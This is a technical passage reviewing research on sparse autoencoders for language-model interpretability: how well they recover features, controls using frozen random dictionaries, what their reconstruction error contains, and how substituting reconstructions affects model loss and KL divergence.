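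The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs (a variant of BatchTopK in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation) explained about as much variance and also recovered almost no features. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK keeping a fixed number of activations on every token, which leaves training less freedom to find alternative solutions.

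In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as researchers believe they are in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can evidently explain most of the variance while missing almost every rare feature, which seriously limits its use for finding rare behavior.

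Reconstruction quality can still help to compare designs. On a different synthetic benchmark with correlated features, the same four designs at 20 active latents ranked in the same order by variance explained (0.77 to 0.90) as by the similarity of their latents to the true features (0.31 to 0.64). However, explaining 0.77 of the variance did not mean that a dictionary had found most of the features.

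### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Without known features to compare against, researchers judge SAEs for real models by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these measures depend on what an SAE has learned. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only when and how strongly the latents are active.
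- With a frozen encoder, the directions that the latents read from stay random, and training adjusts their thresholds and the dictionary.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each dictionary direction may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how accurately the best one or five latents predict a property such as a text's language or sentiment. Causal editing measures whether exchanging latents can change one fact the model gives about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

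| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Labels written by a language model were also almost as accurate for the soft-frozen latents as for the trained ones (0.88 compared with 0.90). Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. One explanation for the probing results is that the dictionary is so large, with 73,728 latents, that some will track almost any concept by chance.

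Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the restricted SAEs as matching the trained ones. In their summary, they use the best restricted version for each measure, but no single version comes close on every measure. Across all sites and designs, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

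The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A latent can therefore learn a good deal about a feature, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of matching a given feature closely. The fully frozen decoder, which does much worse at reconstruction and causal editing, is the stricter control.

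Shi and colleagues add that training still adjusts whichever parts are not frozen, so the controls show only that some scores are weak evidence about the learned directions. They also point out that all SAEs scored close to 0.5 on causal editing at the other two sites tested, so only the comparison at layer 12 of Gemma is informative. In a more specific test, however, Makelov and colleagues tried to change GPT-2 small's answer in the task with Mary and John by editing a few latents, and dictionaries with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

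A related control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on random versions of Pythia models often scored about as well on reconstruction and automated labeling as SAEs trained on the real ones. Tests against known facts again distinguish the two better. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs whose latents could be used to reconstruct a chess board with a score of 0.85 for a model trained on chess games, but only 0.01 for a random model. Linear classifiers scored 0.98 on the trained model's activations, so the SAEs had left out some of the information about the board in those activations.

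Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general. But they also suggest that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to language models, because its frozen versions also score well on language models. That inference is weak because, by their own argument, these scores do not measure whether an SAE has found the right features.

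### Many dictionaries for one direction

When massive activations, the enormous values on certain tokens, put nearly all of the variance along one direction, the activations do not determine which latents an SAE should use. Delisle and Tan proved that infinitely many TopK dictionaries can perfectly reconstruct a signal along a single direction.

A latent that points along v can reconstruct the activation 10v with strength 10. But if q is any direction perpendicular to v, two latents pointing along 0.5v + 0.87q and 0.5v − 0.87q, each with strength 10, also add up to 10v because their q parts cancel. Other angles work too. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it does not favor either solution if both fit within k.

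This ambiguity distorts measurements of importance. Setting one of the two latents to zero leaves 5v plus or minus 8.7q. The squared error is 100, as large as if the SAE had deleted the entire signal, and most of it lies along q, where the original activation had no component. This ablation therefore exaggerates how much the model depends on any property the latent might represent.

Delisle and Tan looked for this effect by training several SAEs on the same model from different random starts. They counted a latent as shared if another run's dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2 small, about 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In the most affected models, latents that partly align with the dominant direction filled the top of the ablation ranking,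 although they made up only about 1% of the dictionary.

These latents also leave almost no others active to describe the rest of the activation. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in SAEs for GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B had directions at least slightly aligned with the dominant one.

The old L1 penalty resolves the ambiguity. In the example, the two tilted latents have a total strength of 20, twice that of the aligned latent, so a penalty on strength favors the aligned one. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. A mild penalty can therefore make a dictionary more reproducible with little effect on either measure, although a strong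 one causes shrinkage. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared 95–100% of their top latents between runs in every model tested. In GPT-2 small, the figure was 17.5% for BatchTopK, 11.5% for a version of JumpReLU and 11% for Gated SAEs, whose penalty does not act on the strengths that reach the decoder.

Alternatively, one can subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This raised the shared portion of the top 50 latents to 73–99.5% in the affected models, and reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 0.8–33.9% in every model. Excluding latents aligned with that direction from the ranking improved reproducibility about as much, without retraining.

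The problem does not arise in every model or layer. Both Gemma 2 models tested already shared most of their top latents, as did the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction accounts for only 11% of the variance. The problem also depends on the kind of ablation. Delisle and Tan tried replacing a latent's activations with other nonzero values of the same latent instead of zero. Without any correction, 83% of the top 50 latents then recurred in GPT-2 small, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B.

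An SAE can devote many latents to a high-variance direction even if the model makes little use of it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Braun and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE to reconstruct activations and another to preserve the model's output and its later activations. The first SAE had 593 latents near one such direction, while the second had two. Replacing the activity along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token.

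Correcting for the dominant direction makes the most important latents reproducible, but with or without the correction, only 44–68% of all latents had a counterpart in another run on the same activations. Much of what an SAE keeps therefore depends on its random starting point.

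## What the reconstruction error contains

An SAE's reconstruction error is the activation minus its reconstruction, e = x − x̂. Some of it may be random noise. Some may come from features that the dictionary has no latents for, or from structure that no sparse dictionary can represent. The SAE can also estimate learned features inaccurately, which adds further error. Researchers can safely ignore noise, but the missing features may include those behind the behavior they are looking for.

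### What "dark matter" refers to

Researchers often call the error dark matter. Chris Olah used the term more narrowly in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), for rare features, which may be the vast majority and may be too rare for any SAE to extract. An SAE that extracted 13 million features had some for San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude also had information about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that there were at least a hundred such places per neighborhood, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had extracted.

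Later writers applied the term to unexplained variance, which is a different quantity. A million missing features that each appear on one token in a billion would add, on average, one feature to every thousandth token, and so very little variance. Shi and colleagues collected dark-matter figures of several kinds, which are not comparable:

| What the figure measures | Model | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
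| Variance of the activations that the SAE explains | Claude 3 Sonnet | at least 65% |
| Variance that would remain unexplained with an unlimited dictionary | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 18.6%, by extrapolation |
| Influence that passes through uninterpreted nodes in a diagram of the computation | an 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts for which such diagrams gave the researchers satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about a quarter |

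The last figure is the researchers' judgment, which they describe as difficult to quantify. None of the four figures shows what the error contains.

### An error that larger dictionaries do not remove

If the error consisted only of features waiting for a latent, a large enough dictionary would eliminate it. Gao and colleagues found that the error of their TopK SAEs instead fell toward a constant as the dictionary grew. For SAEs with about 60 active latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve behind the second row of the table is

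FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 M^(−0.317)

where M is the number of latents. By this formula, 16,384 latents leave 31% of the variance unexplained, about a million leave 22%, and no number gets below 18.6%. That floor lies beyond the largest dictionary in the fit, so it describes the curve and does not prove that the error is irreducible.

Gao and colleagues suggested that part of each activation has no structure. They trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. The error scaled as dictionary size to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for the real activations. Ignoring the constant, a dictionary ten times larger would reduce the error by 9% on the noise and by 45% on the activations. Noise would therefore produce an error that barely shrinks as the dictionary grows, but so could other things.

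A sparse code poorly captures any variation that spreads evenly over many directions, whether or not the model uses it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that if such variation covers k perpendicular directions, a code with K active entries captures at most a share on the order of K log k / k. For K = 60 and k = 2,304, the number of dimensions in Gemma-2-2B, this bound is about 0.2, up to a constant factor. With K fixed, the share falls toward zero as k grows.

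SAEs can capture some directions even when they are active on many tokens, typically with two latents that point in opposite directions. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) removed the subspace covered by an SAE's most frequently active latents, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer frequently active latents. Removing the subspace covered by an equal number of rarely active latents did not have this effect. The activations themselves therefore contain dense structure.

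Adding latents may also fail to capture the missing features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as a choice of how many latents to allocate to each feature. If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, the best use of N latents is to cover the N most common features. This is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, in which SAEs recovered almost only frequent features. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly better on features of medium frequency in that test, but missed some of the most common ones.

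Some features have more than one dimension, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small arranges the days of the week. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever smaller arcs. An SAE may therefore reduce its loss more by adding latents to a common circular feature than by learning a rare feature. In a simulation with one multidimensional feature, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

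Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether this happens in language models, because nobody knows how common the real features are or what shapes they have. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features vary in this way, they would not use up the dictionary's latents.

### Splitting the error by linear regression

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error directly by asking how much of it one can predict from the activation. They used 329 existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and proceeded as follows:

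1. They ran each model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations.
2. For each SAE, they computed the error e on every activation.
3. On 150,000 of the activations, they fitted the matrix B (and an offset) for which Bx comes closest to e.
4. They tested the prediction on the remaining 97,000 activations.

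The prediction Bx is the linear error, and e − Bx is the nonlinear error. R² is the share of the error's variance that Bx accounts for. Engels and colleagues also fitted a simpler regression, which uses a weighted sum of the activation's entries to predict only the squared length of the error.

A two-coordinate activation (u, v) shows what the split can separate. If an SAE has learned only the first direction and reconstructs it perfectly, its error is (0, v), and a matrix that deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second predicts this error exactly. If the SAE has learned both directions but its gate zeroes any v below 1, the error is v when v is below 1 and zero otherwise, which no linear function can match.

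### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues summarize their result as predicting about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm, or length, but the underlying figures vary more than this suggests. R² for the error vector ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active latents. For the squared length, the range was 70% to 95%, although their results by layer are lower in the first few layers and drop steeply in the last few. Shi and colleagues add that R² for the vector is averaged over its coordinates, so coordinates with little variance count as much as those with a lot. Predicting "half of the error vector" therefore does not necessarily mean predicting half of the error's total variance.

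In most layers of Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the length of the error much better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation or the model's prediction loss did. In the first few layers, the token's identity was the best predictor.

SAEs of different sizes also tend to make their larger errors on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents. Multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted the larger SAE's error well, though less well the more the two differed in size. Larger dictionaries mostly reduce the error without changing which contexts are hard to reconstruct. This result alone does not rule out random noise in the activations, because all the SAEs reconstruct the same activations, and noise that varied by chance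 from token to token would also recur across them.

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), increasing the dictionary size at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. This was also true token by token. In the other layers they checked, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size, although few SAEs were available for comparison.

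If the trend continues, new latents will remove only linear error, so the features that a larger dictionary would learn must be part of that error. The fitted curve for total error also levels off above the nonlinear error, so even an unlimited dictionary would leave some linearly predictable error.

### Tests of the two parts

To check that the split reflects a real difference, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The error came from an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and its linear and nonlinear parts were about the same size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on the linear part. Labels written by a language model were also about five percentage points less accurate for the latents from the nonlinear part.

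Both differences are small, and they come from a single starting SAE. The second SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that part has some structure. The first SAE left more than half of the variance in the linear error unexplained, so that part is not easy to express as a sparse sum. The results support a difference of degree between the two parts.

The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that this error contains fewer unlearned features. Suppose that an activation x is a sum of perpendicular features with directions wᵢ of length 1, each either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. Its squared length is the sum of sᵢ² over the features present, which equals the linear readout a · x with a = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …. If strengths vary or directions overlap, the prediction is only approximate. The squared length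 of whole activations was almost perfectly predictable, as expected if they are sums of this kind.

Both the linear and the nonlinear error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which raises the model's prediction loss, and then added back one of the two errors. Each addition reversed part of the increase, roughly in proportion to the size of the error added back, though the linear error perhaps had a slightly larger effect for its size. Discarding nonlinear error is therefore no safer than discarding an equal amount of linear error.

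Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's directions but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that picks latents and strengths separately for each activation. With the same number of active latents, this lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear error. They also tried to predict the error from the outputs of SAEs on the preceding layer and on the components that write to the same point in the residual stream. These outputs predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error, so latents from just before a layer can express only a small part of what its SAE misses.

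### Error that the SAE introduces

Engels and colleagues explain these findings with a model in which an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, which could be noise or anything else that a few directions cannot capture. If fᵢwᵢ is the true contribution of feature i and zᵢdᵢ is the SAE's version of it, the error has three parts:

e = dense component + Σ fᵢwᵢ (unlearned features) + Σ (fᵢwᵢ − zᵢdᵢ) (learned features)

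The last sum is the introduced error, which can be large even when the SAE has a latent for every feature in the activation. If a feature has strength 5 and the SAE reconstructs it at 4, the sum includes the difference of 1. It also includes the whole contribution of any learned feature that is too weak to pass the gate, and of any latent that is active when its feature is absent.

On this account, the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error. The account explains why the nonlinear error does not shrink with a larger dictionary. It is also consistent with gradient pursuit failing to reduce the nonlinear error, but only if most of the introduced error comes from imperfect directions or the limit on active latents, which gradient pursuit does not change. If most of the introduced error came from the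 encoder's choice of latents and strengths, gradient pursuit should have reduced it by choosing them better.

Nobody can observe the three parts in a real activation, so Engels and colleagues set up a test in which they could control them. They took an SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, and passed them through the same SAE again. They masked latents to simulate unlearned features, added Gaussian noise to the input to simulate the dense component, and added noise to the output to simulate introduced error. The regression's estimates correlated strongly with the matching noise (0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced error) and weakly with the other noise (0.10 and 0.14).

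The method failed on a second kind of artificial data. When the activations were sparse sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, the estimated nonlinear error rose and fell with the number of masked features, even though the researchers had added no noise. Engels and colleagues attribute this to random directions poorly imitating language-model activations. They may be right, but the successful test used data produced by an SAE, and real activations may contain structure that SAEs never reproduce. The interpretation of nonlinear error as introduced error is therefore still a hypothesis.

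### Why predictable error need not mean missing features

The linear error can include noise, so it is not a count of the features that a better SAE would find. In the two-coordinate example, the matrix predicts (0, v) equally well whether v is a feature or Gaussian noise, as long as v occupies a direction that the SAE ignores. Shi and colleagues therefore take the regression as evidence of predictable structure, not of interpretable features.

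Shrinkage can also produce predictable error. If an SAE returned exactly 90% of every activation, its error would be the remaining 10%, which is perfectly predictable from the activation even though nothing is missing from the dictionary. The Gemma SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% too short. Engels and colleagues checked for shrinkage by comparing the predicted error with the activation. Pure shrinkage would make the two point in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1, but the actual value was around 0.5. Shrinkage may contribute to the linear error, but it cannot account for most of it.

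The boundary is also uncertain in the other direction. The regression can fully recover the unlearned features only if their directions are perpendicular to those of the learned ones. Where directions overlap, as they do in superposition, part of an unlearned feature ends up in the nonlinear error. Conversely, any introduced error that is linearly predictable inflates the estimate of the dense component.

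### Evidence from specialized text

Training a second SAE on the error is a more direct test for missing features. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) took SAEs trained on general text and measured their errors on chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates. For each domain, they trained a small SAE with 1,024 latents, about five of them active per token, to reconstruct that error. They then added its output to the first SAE's reconstruction.

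| Text | Model | Variance explained before | Variance explained after | Share of the unexplained variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.716 | 34% |
| Chemistry | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.551 | 0.702 | 34% |
| Russian | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.455 | 0.725 | 50% |
| Russian | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.657 | 0.713 | 16% |
| UN debates | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.693 | 0.774 | 26% |
| UN debates | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.668 | 0.756 | 27% |

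If the error were noise, five extra active latents could not have reduced it this much. The new latents changed the results on general text by less than 1%, so they describe something specific to each subject. The experiment provides less evidence about ordinary text, because the Qwen SAE had learned from English educational web pages and predictably lacked latents for Russian.

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so using more of them for one subject leaves fewer for others. Retraining the whole SAE on UN debates raised the variance explained on the debates to 0.850 but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

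O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 exam questions and research summaries. On layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models, these SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. They also learned latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, whereas the medical latents in a general SAE tended to respond to words like "often" and "used". Some of the gain in explained variance may be due to the uniformity of the text, since the researchers put every example into the same format.

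O'Neill and colleagues then repeated Engels and colleagues' regressions on Gemma 2 9B. The medical SAEs left a smaller error than the general ones, and less of it was linearly predictable. The researchers conclude that specialized SAEs learn the linear structure of their subject and leave a smaller, more purely nonlinear error. One would expect this drop in predictable error if the general SAEs had been missing medical features, and it agrees with the experiment on chemistry and Russian.

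However, the nonlinear error, which O'Neill and colleagues define as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error, was higher for the medical SAEs. If it is mostly introduced error, specialized training reduced the number of missing features but made the SAE's mistakes with learned features somewhat larger. It would then be premature to say, as they do, that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features that a subject requires.

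### Which features can stay in the error

Training also influences which features end up in the error. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that a dictionary must satisfy if no small change can improve it. Dorrell assumes an L1 penalty of 2λ per unit of latent activation and an encoder that always finds the best latent activations.

Take a feature that the dictionary leaves out, and subtract its mean strength. Let σ² be its variance, and let min and max be its lowest and highest values on inputs where a given latent is inactive. If θ is the angle between the feature's direction and the latent's, the feature can stay in the error only if

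λ · min / σ² ≤ −cos θ ≤ λ · max / σ²

The condition must hold for every latent. If it fails for one, the SAE can lower its loss by making that latent respond partly to the missing feature, because the better reconstruction outweighs the extra penalty.

Suppose a feature for Labradors has strength 1 on 10% of inputs and is absent from the rest. With the mean subtracted, its values are 0.9 and −0.1, and its variance is 0.09. If the penalty λ is 0.05 and the feature occurs independently of some latent, both values appear while that latent is inactive, so the feature can stay in the error as long as its cosine similarity with the latent is between −0.5 and 0.056. Doubling the penalty or halving the feature's strength doubles this range. An SAE can therefore leave out more when the penalty is stronger, and it can leave out weak features more easily than strong ones.

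The result changes if the latent represents dogs in general. Labradors never appear when the dog latent is inactive, so the only value left is −0.1 and both bounds become −0.056. The Labrador feature can then stay in the error only if its cosine similarity with the dog latent is exactly 0.056. At any other value, including zero, training will mix some of the feature into the dog latent. An SAE of this kind therefore cannot cleanly omit a subcategory while representing the category. It either splits the category or has a latent that responds to the category in a slightly distorted way.

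Looser relationships cause problems in one direction only. Dorrell's example is a feature for yellow that is weak at night and reaches full strength only in daytime. This feature can remain in the error alongside a daytime latent unless their two directions are strongly opposed.

The same theory implies that once the length of the error is at most λ on every input, adding another latent cannot lower the training loss. An SAE with an L1 penalty may therefore stop improving before its error reaches zero, for reasons unrelated to the model. This cannot explain the constant that Gao and colleagues found, because they used TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

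Dorrell tested the condition on SAEs for GPT-2 small trained on ordinary web text. The clearest violations appeared on computer code and involved latents that responded to whitespace in code but to formatting or unusual characters in the web text. Indentation carries meaning in code, so a dictionary trained on code would have represented it differently. A researcher could use such violations as an easily computed sign that an SAE no longer suits the text it is processing.

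Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell checked them only for pairs and small sets of latents. The conditions also do not apply directly to the SAEs in the regression experiments, which used JumpReLU and TopK gates without an L1 penalty. There is no comparable account of which features training will leave in the error for those designs.

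## What the reconstruction error does to the model's output

The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much it matters to the model's output, because the output is more sensitive to some directions in the activations than to others. Researchers therefore remove the error from the activations while the model runs and measure how much the predictions change.

### The substitution test

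The model runs as usual up to the chosen layer, where the researcher replaces each activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂. The later layers then compute from x̂. If the SAE reconstructs the residual stream at every token position, the later layers receive no other information about the text, so information in the error cannot affect the output. Replacing a single component, such as one layer's attention output, is a milder change because it leaves the rest of the stream intact.

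Researchers report the result as an increase in loss or as a KL divergence. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens before and after the substitution. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.4 and 0.1. If the substitution swaps the last two probabilities, the loss on this token stays at 0.69, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

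A substitution can even look beneficial by the loss and harmful by the KL divergence. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions improve the model's loss, although the KL divergence is about 4.5 times as high as with a TopK SAE. It attributes both results to removing activity that does not help prediction, and argues that the higher KL divergence does not indicate a worse reconstruction. That may be so if the goal is good predictions. For explaining the original model, though, the KL divergence is more relevant, because a model that predicts better than the original is not doing the same computation.

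### Loss recovered

Many papers convert the increase in loss into a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the model's loss when the researcher replaces the activations with zeros. A reconstruction scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than zeros. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses this formula, following the SAEBench protocol. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also divides the KL divergence by its value under zero ablation.

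Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the SAE has a loss of 3, and the model with zeroed activations has a loss of 13. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or 91%, but the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) has fallen from 13.5% to 5.0%. The score is high because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much, even above the 10.8 that would come from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. An SAE that raised the loss to 7, a typical probability of 1 in 1,100 for the correct token, would still score 55%.

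Mean ablation is a stricter baseline than zero ablation. If it gave a loss of 7 in the example, the SAE with a loss of 3 would score 80% instead of 91%. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses mean ablation, so a score of 0 means the reconstruction preserves the model's loss no better than the average activation does. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses it, because zeroing the residual stream puts the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Shi and colleagues point out that scores from the two baselines are not comparable.

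A high score also doesn't show that the SAE has found the right latents. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on models trained on board games, where the state of the board is known. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than SAEs with another kind of sparsity penalty, but the latter represented the board as well or better. Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved the representation of the board without visibly changing the measures that don't depend on the board state.

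### Lost performance as training compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter measure in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It is the computation needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted, as a fraction of the computation used to train the original model.

Training on more compute lowers a model's loss, but with diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. If a substitution raises the loss from L₁ to L₂, the new loss matches that of a model trained with a fraction (L₁/L₂)²⁰ of the compute. This fraction is 12% when the loss rises from 4.5 to 5.0, but only 0.3% when it rises from 1.5 to 2.0, so the same increase in loss does much more damage to a strong model. The SAE that recovered 91% of the loss raised it from 2 to 3, which on this curve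 is equivalent to training with 0.03% of the compute.

Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million latents and reconstructed GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. It scored 98.2% on loss recovered, with zero ablation as the baseline. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

These two results are compatible. If zeroing the activations adds 11 to the loss, as in the earlier example, the missing 1.8% is an increase of 0.2. This raises a starting loss of 2 to 2.2. On the illustrative curve, a model trained with about 15% of the original compute has that loss.

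The compute measure requires a curve that relates loss to compute for the model being studied. Fitting one usually means training a series of smaller models, so most papers report loss or loss recovered instead. The measure also describes only average performance. GPT-4 without the error and a smaller model with the same loss may each have abilities that the other lacks. Finally, the 10% figure is for a substitution at a single layer, whereas tracing a computation through the model requires reconstructions at several layers.

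The performance that survives the substitution is not fully explained, since some active latents may have no clear meaning. To test this, Gao and colleagues explained each latent of SAEs for GPT-2 small simply, using short token patterns with wildcards. They replaced the latents' activations with the values the patterns predicted and ran the rest of the model on the result. This preserved more of the model's performance than an account based on pairs of adjacent tokens, and SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents did better.

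Performance has to be measured directly because the size of a reconstruction error does not fully determine how much harm it does. When Gao and colleagues varied the dictionary size at a fixed L0, the increase in loss closely followed the squared error. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than SAEs with other gates.

### Comparing SAE errors with random ones

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Substituting the reconstructions in the residual stream raised the KL divergence and the loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as substituting the random points. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

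Shrinkage did not explain the difference. Errors building up over many tokens did not explain it either, since the difference remained when Gurnee changed the activation of only one token. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the squared error further might not make them more faithful.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but objected to the comparison. Gurnee's random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose activations vary mainly along 50 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, and later layers respond only to those 50. A random vector would have, on average, 6.5% of its squared length in those dimensions. An SAE's error comes from real activity that the dictionary missed, so a much larger share of the error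 is likely to lie in them.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore made random vectors that vary in the same way as real activations. They drew two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, subtracted one from the other, and scaled the difference to the required length. In a second version, they subtracted one real activation from another. If activations are weighted sums of features, such a difference is too:

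x₁ − x₂ = Σ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] wᵢ

Earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel had also matched the covariance, but moved each activation directly toward another, either real or artificial. Such a move subtracts part of the original activation, so it partly erases what that activation represented. Lee and Heimersheim found that these moves changed the output more than the new ones did, which made them an unfair standard for SAE errors.

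In layer 6, substituting SAE reconstructions raised the KL divergence about as much as the new random vectors did, at various L0 values. In other layers, the new baselines were generally closer to the SAE errors than the old one was, but how close they were varied considerably. One reason may be that matching the covariance does not always match the model's sensitivity, as Quemy's results for GPT-2 small's final layer suggest.

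The new comparison makes SAE errors look less unusual, but they are still harmful, since they cause the same KL divergence as before. If the errors in layer 6 consisted of activity that has no effect on the model's output, they should have done less harm than a random mixture of ordinary activity, but they did about as much. The errors in that layer therefore seem to involve directions that affect the output about as much as the model's other activity does.

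### Plateaus around activations

The effect of an error also depends on its length, but not proportionally, because of the stable regions, or plateaus, described earlier. Lee and Heimersheim also observed plateaus when they moved activations gradually in a fixed direction. The KL divergence typically stayed almost flat before it began to climb.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) studied these plateaus in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took 1,000 ten-token prompts, moved the last token's activation in an early layer of GPT-2 small in 100 steps of length 0.5, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved. They preferred this measure to the KL divergence, which tends to obscure the plateaus.

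Real activations had flatter plateaus around them than random points with the same mean and covariance did. This may be because the model corrects small errors, which it would need to do if features in superposition interfere with one another. Such correction would also explain how a model could tolerate a small reconstruction error.

Giglemiani and colleagues also built synthetic activations from SAE latents. In the simpler version, they replaced each active latent with another that was active about equally often, and kept its strength. In the more careful version, they also matched how closely the latents' directions aligned with the strongest latent. They then moved real activations toward each kind of target and recorded where the final layer's response was steepest:

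| Target of the move | Average distance at the steepest response |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, with matched alignment | 21.7 |
| Synthetic, simpler version | 24.8 |
| Random point | 26.2 |

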